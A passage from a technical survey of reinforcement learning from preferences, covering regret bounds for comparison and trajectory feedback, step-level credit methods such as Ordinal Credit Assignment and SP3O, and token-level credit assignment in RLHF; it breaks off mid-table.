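All the bounds so far assume some underlying score. Wang and colleagues also consider judges whose preferences are cyclic, as in rock, paper, scissors. No single policy is then the best, but there is always a random mixture of policies that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. They find this mixture by letting two copies of the agent compete, each earning 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the verdict depends only on where the trajectories end, two ordinary no-regret algorithms can play this game.

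Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Adversarial Preferences in Tabular MDPs*, go further and let the preferences change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. In every state, the agent picks two of K arms and learns which one wins. Tsuchiya et al. rate an arm by its Borda score, the probability that it beats an opponent chosen uniformly at random. For any algorithm, there are tasks on which regret grows at least as fast as (H²SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The regret of their own algorithms grows as T^(2/3).

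The agent cannot achieve the usual √T regret because comparing good arms with each other reveals too little about their Borda scores. Suppose arms A and B beat each other equally often, but A beats a weak arm C 90 per cent of the time and B beats it only 60 per cent. A has the higher Borda score, but the agent cannot learn this by comparing A with B. It has to play C, which adds regret because C is a weak arm.

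A rough calculation gives the exponent. If the agent uses a share γ of its T episodes for such comparisons, they add about γT to its regret. Its estimates then have an error of about 1/√(γT), which adds T/√(γT) = √(T/γ) over all the episodes. The two terms are equal when γ = T^(−1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the agent uses 10,000 for exploration and its regret is of the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 if regret grew as √T. To halve its average regret, it needs eight times as many episodes, rather than the four times needed with √T regret.

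Changing preferences alone don't explain the slower rate. An agent that sees numerical losses can keep its regret to about √(HSAT) even if an adversary chooses the losses, because every loss it observes while playing well also improves its estimates.

### What does feedback on whole trajectories cost?

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, isolate the information lost through aggregation. Their agent receives the sum of the rewards at the end of each trajectory but never sees the reward for a single step. It estimates the rewards for individual steps by least squares from the visit counts, much as DPS does from differences in visit counts.

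If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its regret over K episodes is at most about SAH√K. The bound for numerical losses at every step, which goes back to Zimin and Neu (2013), is H√(SAK) when the same square at different steps counts as different states. The preference bound is larger by a factor of √(SA), which is 10 on the grid with 25 squares and four moves. Average regret shrinks as 1/√K, so an agent learning from preferences would need about 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average. These are upper bounds, and the true gap may be smaller.

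Feedback on whole trajectories rather than single steps therefore increases the data needed by a polynomial factor when the return is the sum of the step rewards, the agent explores properly, and it sees that sum as a number. If the agent sees only which of two sums is larger, the factor for the slope of the judge's curve also multiplies the data needed. That factor stays moderate as long as the returns differ by only a few points on the judge's scale.

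If one of these conditions fails, the number of trajectories needed can become exponential. Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent could use the summed rewards to adjust its policy directly, without estimating each step's reward. But when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, that method may need a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with H.

Without additivity, no algorithm can avoid the problem. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, and the judge likes one sequence and is indifferent among the rest. There are about a million sequences, so even if the judge can answer "no preference", the agent needs some 260,000 comparisons on average to find the right one. If the judge instead marked each step as right or wrong, the agent would know the right sequence after one attempt. The bound in *Dueling RL* doesn't help here, because describing this judge would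 take about a million features, one for each sequence.

### Continuous states

The bounds that depend on S are useless for tasks with continuous states, such as the pendulum. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) replace the table with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with this similarity, so each verdict also gives information about nearby states.

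The PROSTO algorithm uses logistic regression to estimate the reward function from judgments of whole trajectories. To explore, it adds a random function to the estimated reward, with larger values where the estimate is less certain. It does this twice, independently, to get two policies to compare. The random function replaces the usual bonus for trajectories the agent knows little about, which the agent can't compute before it knows where the trajectory will go.

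The regret over K comparisons grows as K to the power

1 − (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1)), with β = 1 + 2ν/d,

where ν measures the smoothness and d is now the number of dimensions of a state-action pair. For very smooth functions the exponent approaches 1/2. A pendulum has three dimensions (angle, speed and force), and with ν = 5/2, a common choice, the exponent is 0.86. The average regret still falls to zero, but halving it takes about 130 times as many comparisons. The bound also contains the inverse slope of the judge's curve, which grows exponentially with the length of the task.

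### Which algorithms can be run?

Some of these bounds belong to procedures that no computer could carry out, because they would have to examine every policy.

| Algorithm | Main work in each round | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|
| DPS, Novoseller and colleagues | Solve two sampled decision processes | Yes, tested with up to 100 states |
| PEPS (2020) | Learn to reach a state and hold duels there | Yes, tested on small tasks |
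| Reward interface with a table, Wang and colleagues | Run a reward-based algorithm and narrow down the rewards | Yes, for comparisons of single steps |
| *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano and colleagues | Search all policies, including those with memory | Only on paper |
| Trajectory scores, optimistic version, Efroni and colleagues | Maximise a convex function over all policies | Only on paper, except for tiny tasks |
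| Trajectory scores, sampling version, Efroni and colleagues | Solve one decision process | Yes |
| Borda scores, policy optimisation, Tsuchiya and colleagues | Update each state by a formula | Yes |
| PROSTO, Pavlovic and colleagues | Fit regressions to all past data | Yes, in polynomial time |

The grid has about 10¹⁵ policies even if we count only those without memory, so the search over all policies in *Dueling RL* is infeasible there. Pavlovic and colleagues credit Wu and Sun (2023) with the first practical algorithm for trajectory preferences in environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The algorithm explores by adding random noise, so it doesn't need to search all policies.

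More practical algorithms often have weaker bounds. The sampling version of the algorithm for trajectory scores has a regret bound √(SA) times larger than the optimistic version's, a factor of 10 on the grid. The bound for the Borda-score algorithm in the table grows with the number of arms as K^(5/3), while the bound for a slower algorithm that solves a large optimisation problem in every episode grows as K^(1/3).

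Sometimes the proof does not cover the version of an algorithm that people use. In the DPS experiments, Gaussian processes, a more flexible model of the rewards, often gave the best results, but the regret guarantee covers only linear regression. Agnihotri and colleagues likewise introduce an efficient approximation to PSPL, which outperformed earlier methods in simulations and in image generation.

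The results for PEPS show how conservative the bounds are. On the 4 × 4 grid where EPMC hardly improved, PEPS almost always found the best policy within 120 walks, enough for 60 comparisons, when the judge made almost no errors. Returns on that grid differ by at least a third of a point, so an accuracy of ε = 0.3 is enough to identify the best policy. With that ε, H²SA/ε² is 12,800.

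## Can comparisons alone give credit to each step?

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) uses more comparisons from the judge instead of fitting a reward model. Several trajectories start from the same state. At chosen time points, the judge compares what happened from that point on in each trajectory still running. An action earns credit if the judge prefers the stretch that began with it to the others.

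PBPI also compared what followed an action, but only the first action of each rollout. Yu repeats the comparison at later steps, so that every action can get a verdict of its own. For trajectory i at step t,

credit(i, t) = (wins − losses) / (number of opponents still running).

A tie counts as neither a win nor a loss, so the credit lies between −1 and 1. The agent then makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely.

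### Four walks from A1

Take the direct walk, the detour, the puddle walk and a fourth walk, the wet detour, which goes to A2 and back and then through the puddle. The judge never errs. Each cell gives the move, the points still to come (which the agent doesn't see) and the credit:

| Walk | Move 1 | Move 4 | Move 6 | Move 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Right from A1: −8, credit 1 | Right from C2: −5, credit 1 | Up from D3: −3, credit 2/3 | Finished |
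| Detour | Up from A1: −10, credit 1/3 | Right from B1: −7, credit 1/3 | Right from C2: −5, credit −1/3 | Right from D4: −2, credit 0 |
| Puddle | Right from A1: −12, credit −1/3 | Up from C2: −9, credit −1/3 | Right from C4: −3, credit 2/3 | Finished |
| Wet detour | Up from A1: −14, credit −1 | Right from B1: −11, credit −1 | Up from C2: −9, credit −1 | Right from D4: −2, credit 0 |

At A1, going right gets an average credit of 1/3 and going up gets −1/3, which is the correct order. At move 4, going right from C2 does better than going up. By move 6 the puddle walk has left the puddle, and its next move gets a credit of 2/3 because the judge considers only the steps still to come. If the judge had compared whole trajectories, that move would have been blamed along with the rest.

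The table also shows a weakness of the comparison, which mixes the quality of the action with the quality of the square. The detour makes the right choice at C2 on move 6 but still gets −1/3, because two of its opponents are already closer to E5.

This requires many comparisons. The four walks make six pairs at each of the first eight moves and one pair at each of the last two, for a total of 50.

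### What the update optimises

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that makes good actions more likely. Over one trajectory, the ordinary update with rewards is

Σ G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where G_t is the reward-to-go and ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that raises the probability of the action taken. Yu shows that, apart from a constant, the comparison update has the same form on average, with G_t replaced:

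Σ c_t · u_t(G_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), with u_t(g) = Pr(G′ < g) − Pr(G′ > g).

G′ is the reward-to-go of another trajectory still running at step t, so u_t is the chance of beating a random opponent minus the chance of losing to it. The factor c_t is the chance that at least one opponent is still running. If half of all walks take ten moves and the rest take eight, a ten-move walk in a group of four still has an opponent at move 9 with probability 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Late moves in unusually long trajectories therefore count for less. Yu compared the formula with 400,000 sampled groups on each of five small random tasks, and without c_t it was wrong by 14 to 124 standard errors.

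As reward-to-go increases, u_t never decreases. If nothing after an action depends on chance, the action with the higher value therefore gets more credit, and the best policy is stable. This ordering occasionally fails when the policy's own later choices are random. In 300 randomly generated deterministic tasks with policies that kept some randomness, the update ranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions in the wrong order.

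The update is weak for actions that the policy rarely takes. If the policy takes the better of two actions with probability ε, the update towards that action is proportional to ε(1 − ε), which is 0.25 when ε is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when ε is 0.01. Policy gradients with rewards slow down near deterministic policies in the same way.

### A gamble that wins nine times in ten

When outcomes depend on chance, the update, like PBPI's sign test, favours the action that wins more often, even if its average return is worse. Suppose a narrow plank lies across the puddle. From C2, going right always returns −5. Crossing the plank returns −4 nine times in ten, but one time in ten the agent falls off and the return is −25. The update favours the plank because it usually wins, although its average return is 0.9 · (−4) + 0.1 · (−25) = −6.1, which is 1.1 points worse than going right.

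Let the policy choose between the two with equal probability. Half of all opponents then get −5, 45 per cent get −4 and 5 per cent get −25:

| Outcome | Chance of beating an opponent | Chance of losing | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, −5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| Plank, −4 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Plank, −25 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The plank's average credit is 0.9 · 0.55 − 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.40, compared with −0.40 for going right. This gap of 0.8 stays the same whatever the policy's current mix of actions, so the agent eventually takes the plank every time.

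Yu tested the problem in a bandit with five arms, one of which won 90 per cent of its comparisons despite a lower mean. Learning from comparisons failed to settle on the best arm in any of 20 runs. So did GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), although it uses numerical returns. GRPO subtracts the group's average return from each return and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which a huge loss also increases. A version that used returns without this scaling found the best arm in all 20 runs. But when Yu multiplied the rewards by 1,000 on an ordinary task, that version succeeded in only 14 of 20 runs, while comparisons were unaffected.

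### Allowing for the state

The detour's undeserved −1/3 at C2 came from meeting opponents on better squares. A critic, which is a learned function that predicts how well things will go from a state, can correct for this. Yu trains one on the same comparisons. The critic gives each state a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted verdict. The agent credits an action with the actual verdict minus the predicted one.

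Suppose the policy tosses a coin at C2 and the critic's predictions are perfect. At move 6, the detour is at C2 and two opponents are at D3 and C4, where only three points remain to be lost. The detour loses to both, as the critic predicted, so neither loss counts against it. The wet detour is also at C2, so the critic predicts an even contest, which the detour wins. The detour's credit is now (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3, and the wet detour's is −1/3. The direct walk at D3 gets zero because it beat only the opponents it was expected to beat.

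The critic raised the credit of both moves at C2 by 2/3, so the difference between them is unchanged. In general, a correction b that depends on the states but not on the action drops out on average, because

Σ_a π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so the agent can't make every action more likely at once. A correction that doesn't depend on the action therefore reduces the noise without changing the expected update. To keep the correction independent of the actions, Yu trains the critic on a batch only after calculating that batch's credits.

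### Does credit for each step help?

Yu ran the method on six simulated tasks with eight trajectories per group. A program made the comparisons using the true rewards-to-go, and the agent received only the comparison results. Yu wrote down the main hypotheses, tests and decision rules before the runs.

One experiment answers a question that Wirth's results left open, namely how much of the loss comes from judging whole trajectories and how much from seeing only who won. Yu varied the two separately, with five runs per cell:

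| Task | Returns, whole trajectory | Comparisons, whole trajectory | Returns, each step | Comparisons, each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 500 | 499 | 499 |
| Acrobot | −90 | −87 | −86 | −86 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 228 | 151 | 242 | 262 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,393 | 1,627 | 1,287 | 1,594 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 2 | −39 | 1,123 | 1,094 |

On HalfCheetah, the agent learned almost nothing from feedback on whole trajectories, whether it received numerical returns or comparisons, and learned fairly well from either when each step got its own credit. The whole problem on that task was therefore aggregation, and replacing returns with comparisons hardly affected learning. On cart pole, acrobot and Hopper, step-by-step credit made little difference. The LunarLander results show the same pattern as HalfCheetah's, but the runs with whole-trajectory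 comparisons varied so much (151 ± 149) that five runs are weak evidence. In a larger test with ten runs, LunarLander was the only task on which Yu could establish that step-by-step comparisons matched step-by-step returns to within 10 per cent.

Yu also compared the method with two others that learn from comparisons, using ten runs per task. One fits a per-step reward to the same comparisons and then trains with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reward-based method. The other is SPO, which Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. SPO scores a whole trajectory by the share of other trajectories it beats, and Yu's implementation divides that score evenly among the steps.

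| Task | Comparisons, no critic | Comparisons with critic | Learned reward | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 1,310 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 2,564 |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 102 |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −208 | −126 |

The critic's gain on HalfCheetah was statistically significant. The learned reward did significantly worse than direct comparisons on LunarLander, where it could explain only about 70 per cent of the verdicts. On HalfCheetah it explained 99 per cent and did as well as the critic. Yu advises checking this figure before fitting a reward, since a reward model that cannot reproduce the verdicts it was trained on is a poor substitute for them.

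PPO with the true rewards scored 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice the best result from comparisons. It had no such lead elsewhere, scoring 1,761 on Hopper and, after longer training, 235 on LunarLander. Training on returns without a critic did no better than comparisons on HalfCheetah, so the lack of numerical rewards alone doesn't explain the gap. PPO's critic, trained on rewards, may account for much of it.

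Yu also let a learned model supply all the credit, without the observed verdicts. The agent learned fastest of all for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse, ending at 798 on HalfCheetah. The model predicted 67 per cent of comparisons correctly throughout, but the policy had found actions that the model overrated. Taranovic and colleagues likewise distrust learned scores for single steps. In the version with the critic, the model only supplies an expectation, which the agent subtracts from what the judge preferred.

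### When the judge is wrong

Yu proves that the expected update doesn't change if the judge errs only when two trajectories are nearly tied, or if it favors whichever comes first. When the order is random, this bias helps each trajectory as often as it hurts. Errors that affect clear and close comparisons alike do more damage. If the judge reverses a quarter of all answers at random, the average credit shrinks by half.

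On LunarLander, Yu set the share of wrong answers to about 25 per cent for each kind of error:

| Errors | No critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| At random | 70 | 259 |
| Near-ties only | 258 | 261 |
| Leaning towards the first option | 250 | 263 |
| First option when unsure | 249 | 263 |

The critic rescued the runs with random errors, presumably because it pools thousands of verdicts, which averages out the mistakes in its predictions. But an update can be right on average and still be noisy enough to ruin a run. On Acrobot, two of ten runs with the critic collapsed when the judge chose the first option whenever it was unsure.

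### How many verdicts does it take?

Eight trajectories make 28 pairs at every step. Yu tried two ways of saving labels: comparing each trajectory with just one opponent per step, which uses about 15 per cent of the pairs, and comparing all pairs at every tenth step, which uses about 10 per cent. In the sparser scheme, the nine actions after each comparison share its credit. These are the shares of the full-budget score that the agent kept:

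| Task and method | One opponent, every step | All pairs, every tenth step | One opponent, every tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, no critic | 98% | 102% | 98% |
| LunarLander, with critic | 98% | 102% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah, no critic | 81% | 99% | 83% |
| HalfCheetah, with critic | 69% | 77% | 64% |

Comparing against a single opponent gives a credit of +1 or −1 that depends heavily on which opponent was used. Waiting ten steps between comparisons loses little, because the rest of a trajectory looks much the same from one step to the next. But on HalfCheetah, the 10 per cent budget worked only without the critic. The critic has less to learn from when there are fewer comparisons, which may be why performance dropped so much with it, although Yu didn't test this.

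Even the reduced budget requires far more comparisons than a person could make. HalfCheetah runs don't end early, so three million steps in groups of eight trajectories give 375,000 time points and 10.5 million pairs. A tenth of that is about a million comparisons, which would take 8,750 hours at half a minute each. Ranking all eight trajectories at once would be more efficient, since one ranking covers 28 pairs, but the agent would still need 37,500 rankings.

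### A language model as the judge

A language model is the obvious judge for budgets like these. Yu gave two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, written descriptions of how LunarLander episodes continued from various points. When the models scored each description from 0 to 10, their scores ordered 57 and 55 per cent of pairs correctly, counting a tie as half right. When they compared two descriptions directly, they got 65 and 66 per cent right. About half of the pairs had equal scores, whereas the stronger model's rankings almost never tied.

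These accuracies are low partly because the reward differs from the stated goal. The models often preferred a lander that had run out of time to one that the program counted as landed. In 76 per cent of the timeouts, the lander was already standing on both legs. The program withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly, and the instructions hadn't mentioned that they had to be off.

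Yu then trained policies on Flash-Lite's judgements, requiring the craft to land on the left half of the pad, a condition the usual reward does not include. Flash-Lite ranked the trajectories in progress every 20 steps. Although it had preferred the left landing in 98 per cent of test pairs before training, every craft crashed in every episode of the first five runs.

The test pairs were the wrong ones. Early in training nearly every comparison is between two crashes, and the descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Yu added these details and ran the experiment again:

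| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, if not crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, PPO | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Reward that includes the requirement, PPO | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Perfect comparisons every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Language model, better descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The agents learned the new requirement in all five runs but landed in only 27 per cent of episodes, with large differences between runs. Another 43 per cent of episodes ran out of time. When comparing two crashes that were nearly equally bad, the judge was still right only 53 per cent of the time. By Yu's theorem, errors on near-ties don't bias the update, but when most comparisons are near-ties, the agent has little else to learn from.

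### Doing without a shared start

Yu's groups start from one state, so the method needs a simulator that can reproduce it. PBPI also needed such a simulator in 2012, but it had to restart in the middle of a task, whereas Yu's method only has to repeat the beginning.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid restarts by having the judge compare two actions in the same state directly. Their algorithm treats the policy's own probabilities as a prediction of the verdict:

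P(a preferred to b) = π(a | s)^α / (π(a | s)^α + π(b | s)^α).

Training makes these predictions fit the verdicts. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the actions' long-run values, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*/α), where β measures how consistent the judge is and Q* includes a bonus for varied behaviour. Ignoring that bonus and setting α = β = 1, the policy at C2 would go right 98 per cent of the time. As before with action preferences, the judge has to know where each action leads. In a grid test, a version of the algorithm for whole trajectories beat learned reward models, but each verdict was the majority vote of 500 simulated annotators.

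Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, let the judge compare short segments that may start anywhere. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate trajectories with the current policy and cut them into segments of L steps.
2. Pair the segments at random and have the judge compare each pair M times.
3. Turn the share of wins p into an estimated difference in value, D = ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Weight D by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the actions in the segments. Adjust the policy to increase the weighted average, and limit how far it can move.

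If 44 of 50 verdicts favour a segment, D is ln(44/6), or about 2 points. The weight in step 4 is a product over the whole segment, so at the start of an update every action in the segment gets the same credit, D. Shorter segments therefore give finer credit, because each D covers fewer actions.

A segment that begins close to the goal may win only because of where it begins. Over many random pairs, this adds noise but no bias. Assmus and colleagues prove that the segments give the right policy gradient up to a constant factor if the judge counts both the rewards in the segment and the value of the position at its end. To judge that value, the judge has to guess how the current policy would continue. This is easier than knowing the best possible continuation, which the regret model requires, because the judge has been watching the current policy.

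The guess sets a lower limit on the useful segment length. If it can be wrong by up to ν, and the judge watches N steps in all, the error in the estimated value is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

with probability 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 to 50 steps reduces the second term from 0.96ν to 0.61ν but makes the first 3.2 times as large, because the same viewing time covers fewer segments. In tests on HalfCheetah, the best length did grow with the amount of viewing.

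SP3O can also avoid the plank, because D measures the size of a difference as well as its direction, but only if the judge's verdicts can reflect that size. A 20-point fall makes one verdict almost certain, and the largest finite D that 50 verdicts can yield is ln 49, or about 3.9. If the fall counted as −3.9, the plank would average 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 3.9 = 0.51 points better than going right, and the agent would take it. If the judge's scale were ten times coarser, the fall would be a difference of 2, which 50 verdicts can measure.

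Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that use no reward model, including an earlier one from the same group, on three simulated robots with 100 runs per setting. On the longest tasks, SP3O beat all three methods on each robot with at least one of its three segment lengths. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes a method that changes the policy's parameters slightly at random, compares trajectories from the old and new policies, and moves the parameters in the direction that wins. This method gives no credit to individual steps, and its error bound grows at least with the square of the number of parameters if the number of verdicts stays fixed.

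The robot experiments favoured SP3O in two ways. The simulated judge didn't have to guess how a segment would continue, because the program used what actually happened next. The team also equalised the number of steps watched rather than the number of verdicts. On a task of 1,000 steps, 45 pairs of trajectories become 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. At 50 verdicts per pair, that makes 112,500 verdicts per round and over 11 million in 100 rounds. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get.

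One such setting is text that a program can evaluate. The same team trained GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, to write less toxic continuations, treating each sentence as a segment and using a toxicity detector to evaluate the text. SP3O did better than an online version of direct preference optimisation and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. Lengthening the continuations from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) made SP3O reduce toxicity sooner but slowed the other two methods.

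### Preferences with no reward behind them

Yu's simulated judge and SP3O's both rank behaviour by an underlying reward, so their preferences can't be cyclic. Preferences would be cyclic if, for example, a judge preferred a walking robot holding itself high to moving fast, moving fast to staying stable, and staying stable to holding itself high. A majority vote among several people can produce such a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent.

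*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with a margin M(x, y), which measures how strongly the judge prefers one state-action pair to another. The only restriction is that the margin of y over x is the negative of the margin of x over y. A policy is optimal if, on average over the steps it visits, it doesn't lose to any other policy.

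To give credit to a step, the agent compares it with the steps that the policy itself usually visits. Let each preference have a margin of 1/2, and suppose the robot spends half its time high, a quarter fast and a quarter stable:

- High: ½ · ¼ − ½ · ¼ = 0
- Fast: ½ · ¼ − ½ · ½ = −1/8
- Stable: ½ · ½ − ½ · ¼ = 1/8

The robot should spend more time being stable, because stability beats the behaviour it currently overuses. Once it divides its time equally, all three values are zero and it has no reason to change. The agent treats these values as rewards and adds them up over later steps to get a Q-value for each action. The algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, multiplies each action's probability by exp(η · Q) and then rescales the probabilities, which resembles EXP3's weight update. The final policy reproduces the average behaviour across all rounds.

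After K rounds, no other policy can beat this one by more than

4 · M_max · τ · √(ln|A| / K),

where M_max is the largest margin and τ reflects how long the policies take to settle into their usual pattern of visits. With M_max = 1/2, τ = 10 and four actions, it takes about 55,000 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.1. The theorem assumes that the agent can compute each round's values exactly, so it counts policy updates and says nothing about how many preferences a judge would have to give.

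If the environment and all the margins are known, finding the exact solution takes surprisingly little computation. A task the size of the grid, with 25 squares and four moves, has 10¹⁵ policies, but a linear program with 126 variables would be enough to solve it. Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove that a policy that depends only on the current state can do as well as any other, so the agent doesn't need to remember its history.

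They tested two versions of the algorithm against SPO on 13 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. The version closest to PPO learned significantly faster on nine tasks and more slowly on one. To find out why, they varied the number of steps over which the agent averages its credit, from one step to the whole task. In most environments, averaging over more steps gave worse results, much as Yu found on HalfCheetah.

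However, only two of the 13 tasks had circular preferences. In the other 11, the margin was the difference between the two steps' true rewards, so the agent effectively received the rewards minus a constant. The advantage over SPO persisted when models trained on 100,000 comparisons per task replaced the true margins, but this reintroduces a learned model of the judge.

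## How is a preference spread over the tokens of a language model's answer?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. But people compare whole answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method, first uses their comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns a single score R(x, y) to a complete answer y to a prompt x. The language model then writes new answers and learns from their scores.

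EPMC would be of little use for language models. The state contains every earlier token, so two answers never share a state again after their first difference. All the credit would go to the first token that differs, even if the only difference there is "The" instead of "A".

As Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, describe it, the usual version of PPO gives the token at step t the reward

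−β · log(π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)), plus R(x, y) if t is the last token.

Here π(y_t) is the probability of the token given everything before it, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, so it can't simply exploit the reward model's mistakes. The score arrives at the last token, but the model can also learn from it about earlier tokens, because the score is part of their reward-to-go.

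### One wrong sentence

Take an answer of 200 tokens, made up of ten sentences of 20 tokens each, with one wrong sentence. Suppose the model makes this mistake half the time, and that an answer scores 4 with the mistake and 6 without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the simplest update:

(R(x, y) − b) · Σ ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before step t and b is a baseline, here the average score of 5. For the answer with the mistake, R − b is −1. The update pushes down all 200 tokens equally, although 180 of them are correct. GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same credit, whereas PPO uses a critic to estimate credit for each token, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

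According to *OPPO* (2026), a token's ideal credit is the change it causes in the expected final score. If the first token of the wrong sentence makes the error certain, the expected score drops from 5 to 4 there, so that token should get −1 and the other 199 should get 0. The ideal credits always add up to the final score minus the expected score at the start, which is −1 here, whereas equal credit gives every token −1 and adds up to −200.

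Over many answers, the undeserved penalties cancel out. Tokens before the mistake appear just as often in answers that score 6, so they get +1 as often as −1. Tokens after the mistake always get −1, but so does any other token the model could have written there, and the probabilities can't all fall at once because they sum to 1.

### The case for leaving the score whole

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that training on the whole answer's score gives the same update, on average, as training on the true reward of each token would. The proof assumes that these token rewards are unknown but add up to the answer's score. For any token, the score is then the sum of the rewards before it and the rewards from it onward. The earlier rewards don't depend on the token, so they add nothing to the average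 update, just as a critic's correction adds nothing.

If that is right, finer credit assignment can only reduce noise. He and colleagues also question where the published gains come from, since a method that adds a second model may add information rather than divide the same information better.

Noise can increase the number of answers needed, though. Suppose each of the ten sentences is equally likely to be right or wrong, and adds one point to the answer's score if right and subtracts one if wrong. An answer then scores two points more on average when a particular sentence is right, but the other nine sentences add noise with a standard deviation of 3. With n answers, half of them right in that sentence, the estimated difference has a standard error of 6/√n. It takes 36 answers for the two-point difference to be twice the standard error, and 396 if each answer has 100 sentences. With perfect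 credit for each sentence, one answer of each kind would be enough. But more answers won't correct a rule that regularly credits the wrong sentence.

PPO has a further difficulty when the reward comes only at the end. To reduce noise, it usually shrinks the influence of later rewards by a factor λ per step and relies on the critic's estimates to make up for what is lost. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used λ = 0.95. Until the critic has learned something, a final score R reaches the first of 200 tokens as 0.95¹⁹⁹ · R, or about 0.00004R. If every token gets R/200 instead, the shrunken rewards that reach the first token add up to about R/10. Even a crude division can therefore speed up early learning. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about exact averages, which an untrained critic doesn't provide.

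### Attention weights

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the division from the reward model itself. To compute its score, the model's last layer puts an attention weight α_t on each token, and these weights add up to 1. Attention Based Credit (ABC) gives each token

α_t · R(x, y).

This needs almost no extra computation. When Chan and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, ABC reached standard RLHF's best average score in fewer than half the steps. They also tested larger models and a control that divided the score equally. These are the average rewards during training:

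| Task | Score at the end | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, equal shares achieved most of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues made the film reviews longer, training with the score at the end often collapsed, while equal shares and ABC remained stable. Much of the benefit of spreading the reward over a long answer seems to come from giving some of it before the end.

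As in Hindsight PRIOR, all tokens' shares of the answer's score have the same sign, so if the score is positive, a mistaken token that receives the most attention also gets the largest reward.

The total reward stays the same, and Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy does too. Their proof treats the rest of the answer as fixed by what the model has written so far. When the model samples its tokens at random, an ordinary update can still favour the worse answer. Suppose an answer scores 10 if it ends with a full stop and 12 if it ends with an exclamation mark, and that the last token gets 90 per cent of the attention if it is a full stop but 10 per cent if it is an exclamation mark. The full stop then gets a reward of 9, and the exclamation mark gets 1.2. Rewards for earlier tokens don't count towards the last one, so the model learns to write the full stop, even though that answer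 scores two points less.

### Changes in the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this problem by applying the reward model to the unfinished answer after every token. Each token gets the change in the score:

R(x, y_≤t) − R(x, y_<t).

RED rewards each token by how much it changes the reward model's score. These rewards add up to R(x, y) minus the score of the prompt alone. The model can't change the prompt, so subtracting its score doesn't change which policy is best. A token's reward-to-go is the final score minus the score of everything before that token. The subtracted score acts as a baseline for PPO, which doesn't change the average update but may reduce its noise. RED can also give a wrong sentence negative credit in a good answer. But the reward model was trained on complete answers, so its score for half a sentence may mean little.

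Li and colleagues compared RED with PPO and ABC on questions from the Nectar dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts:

| Task and base model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
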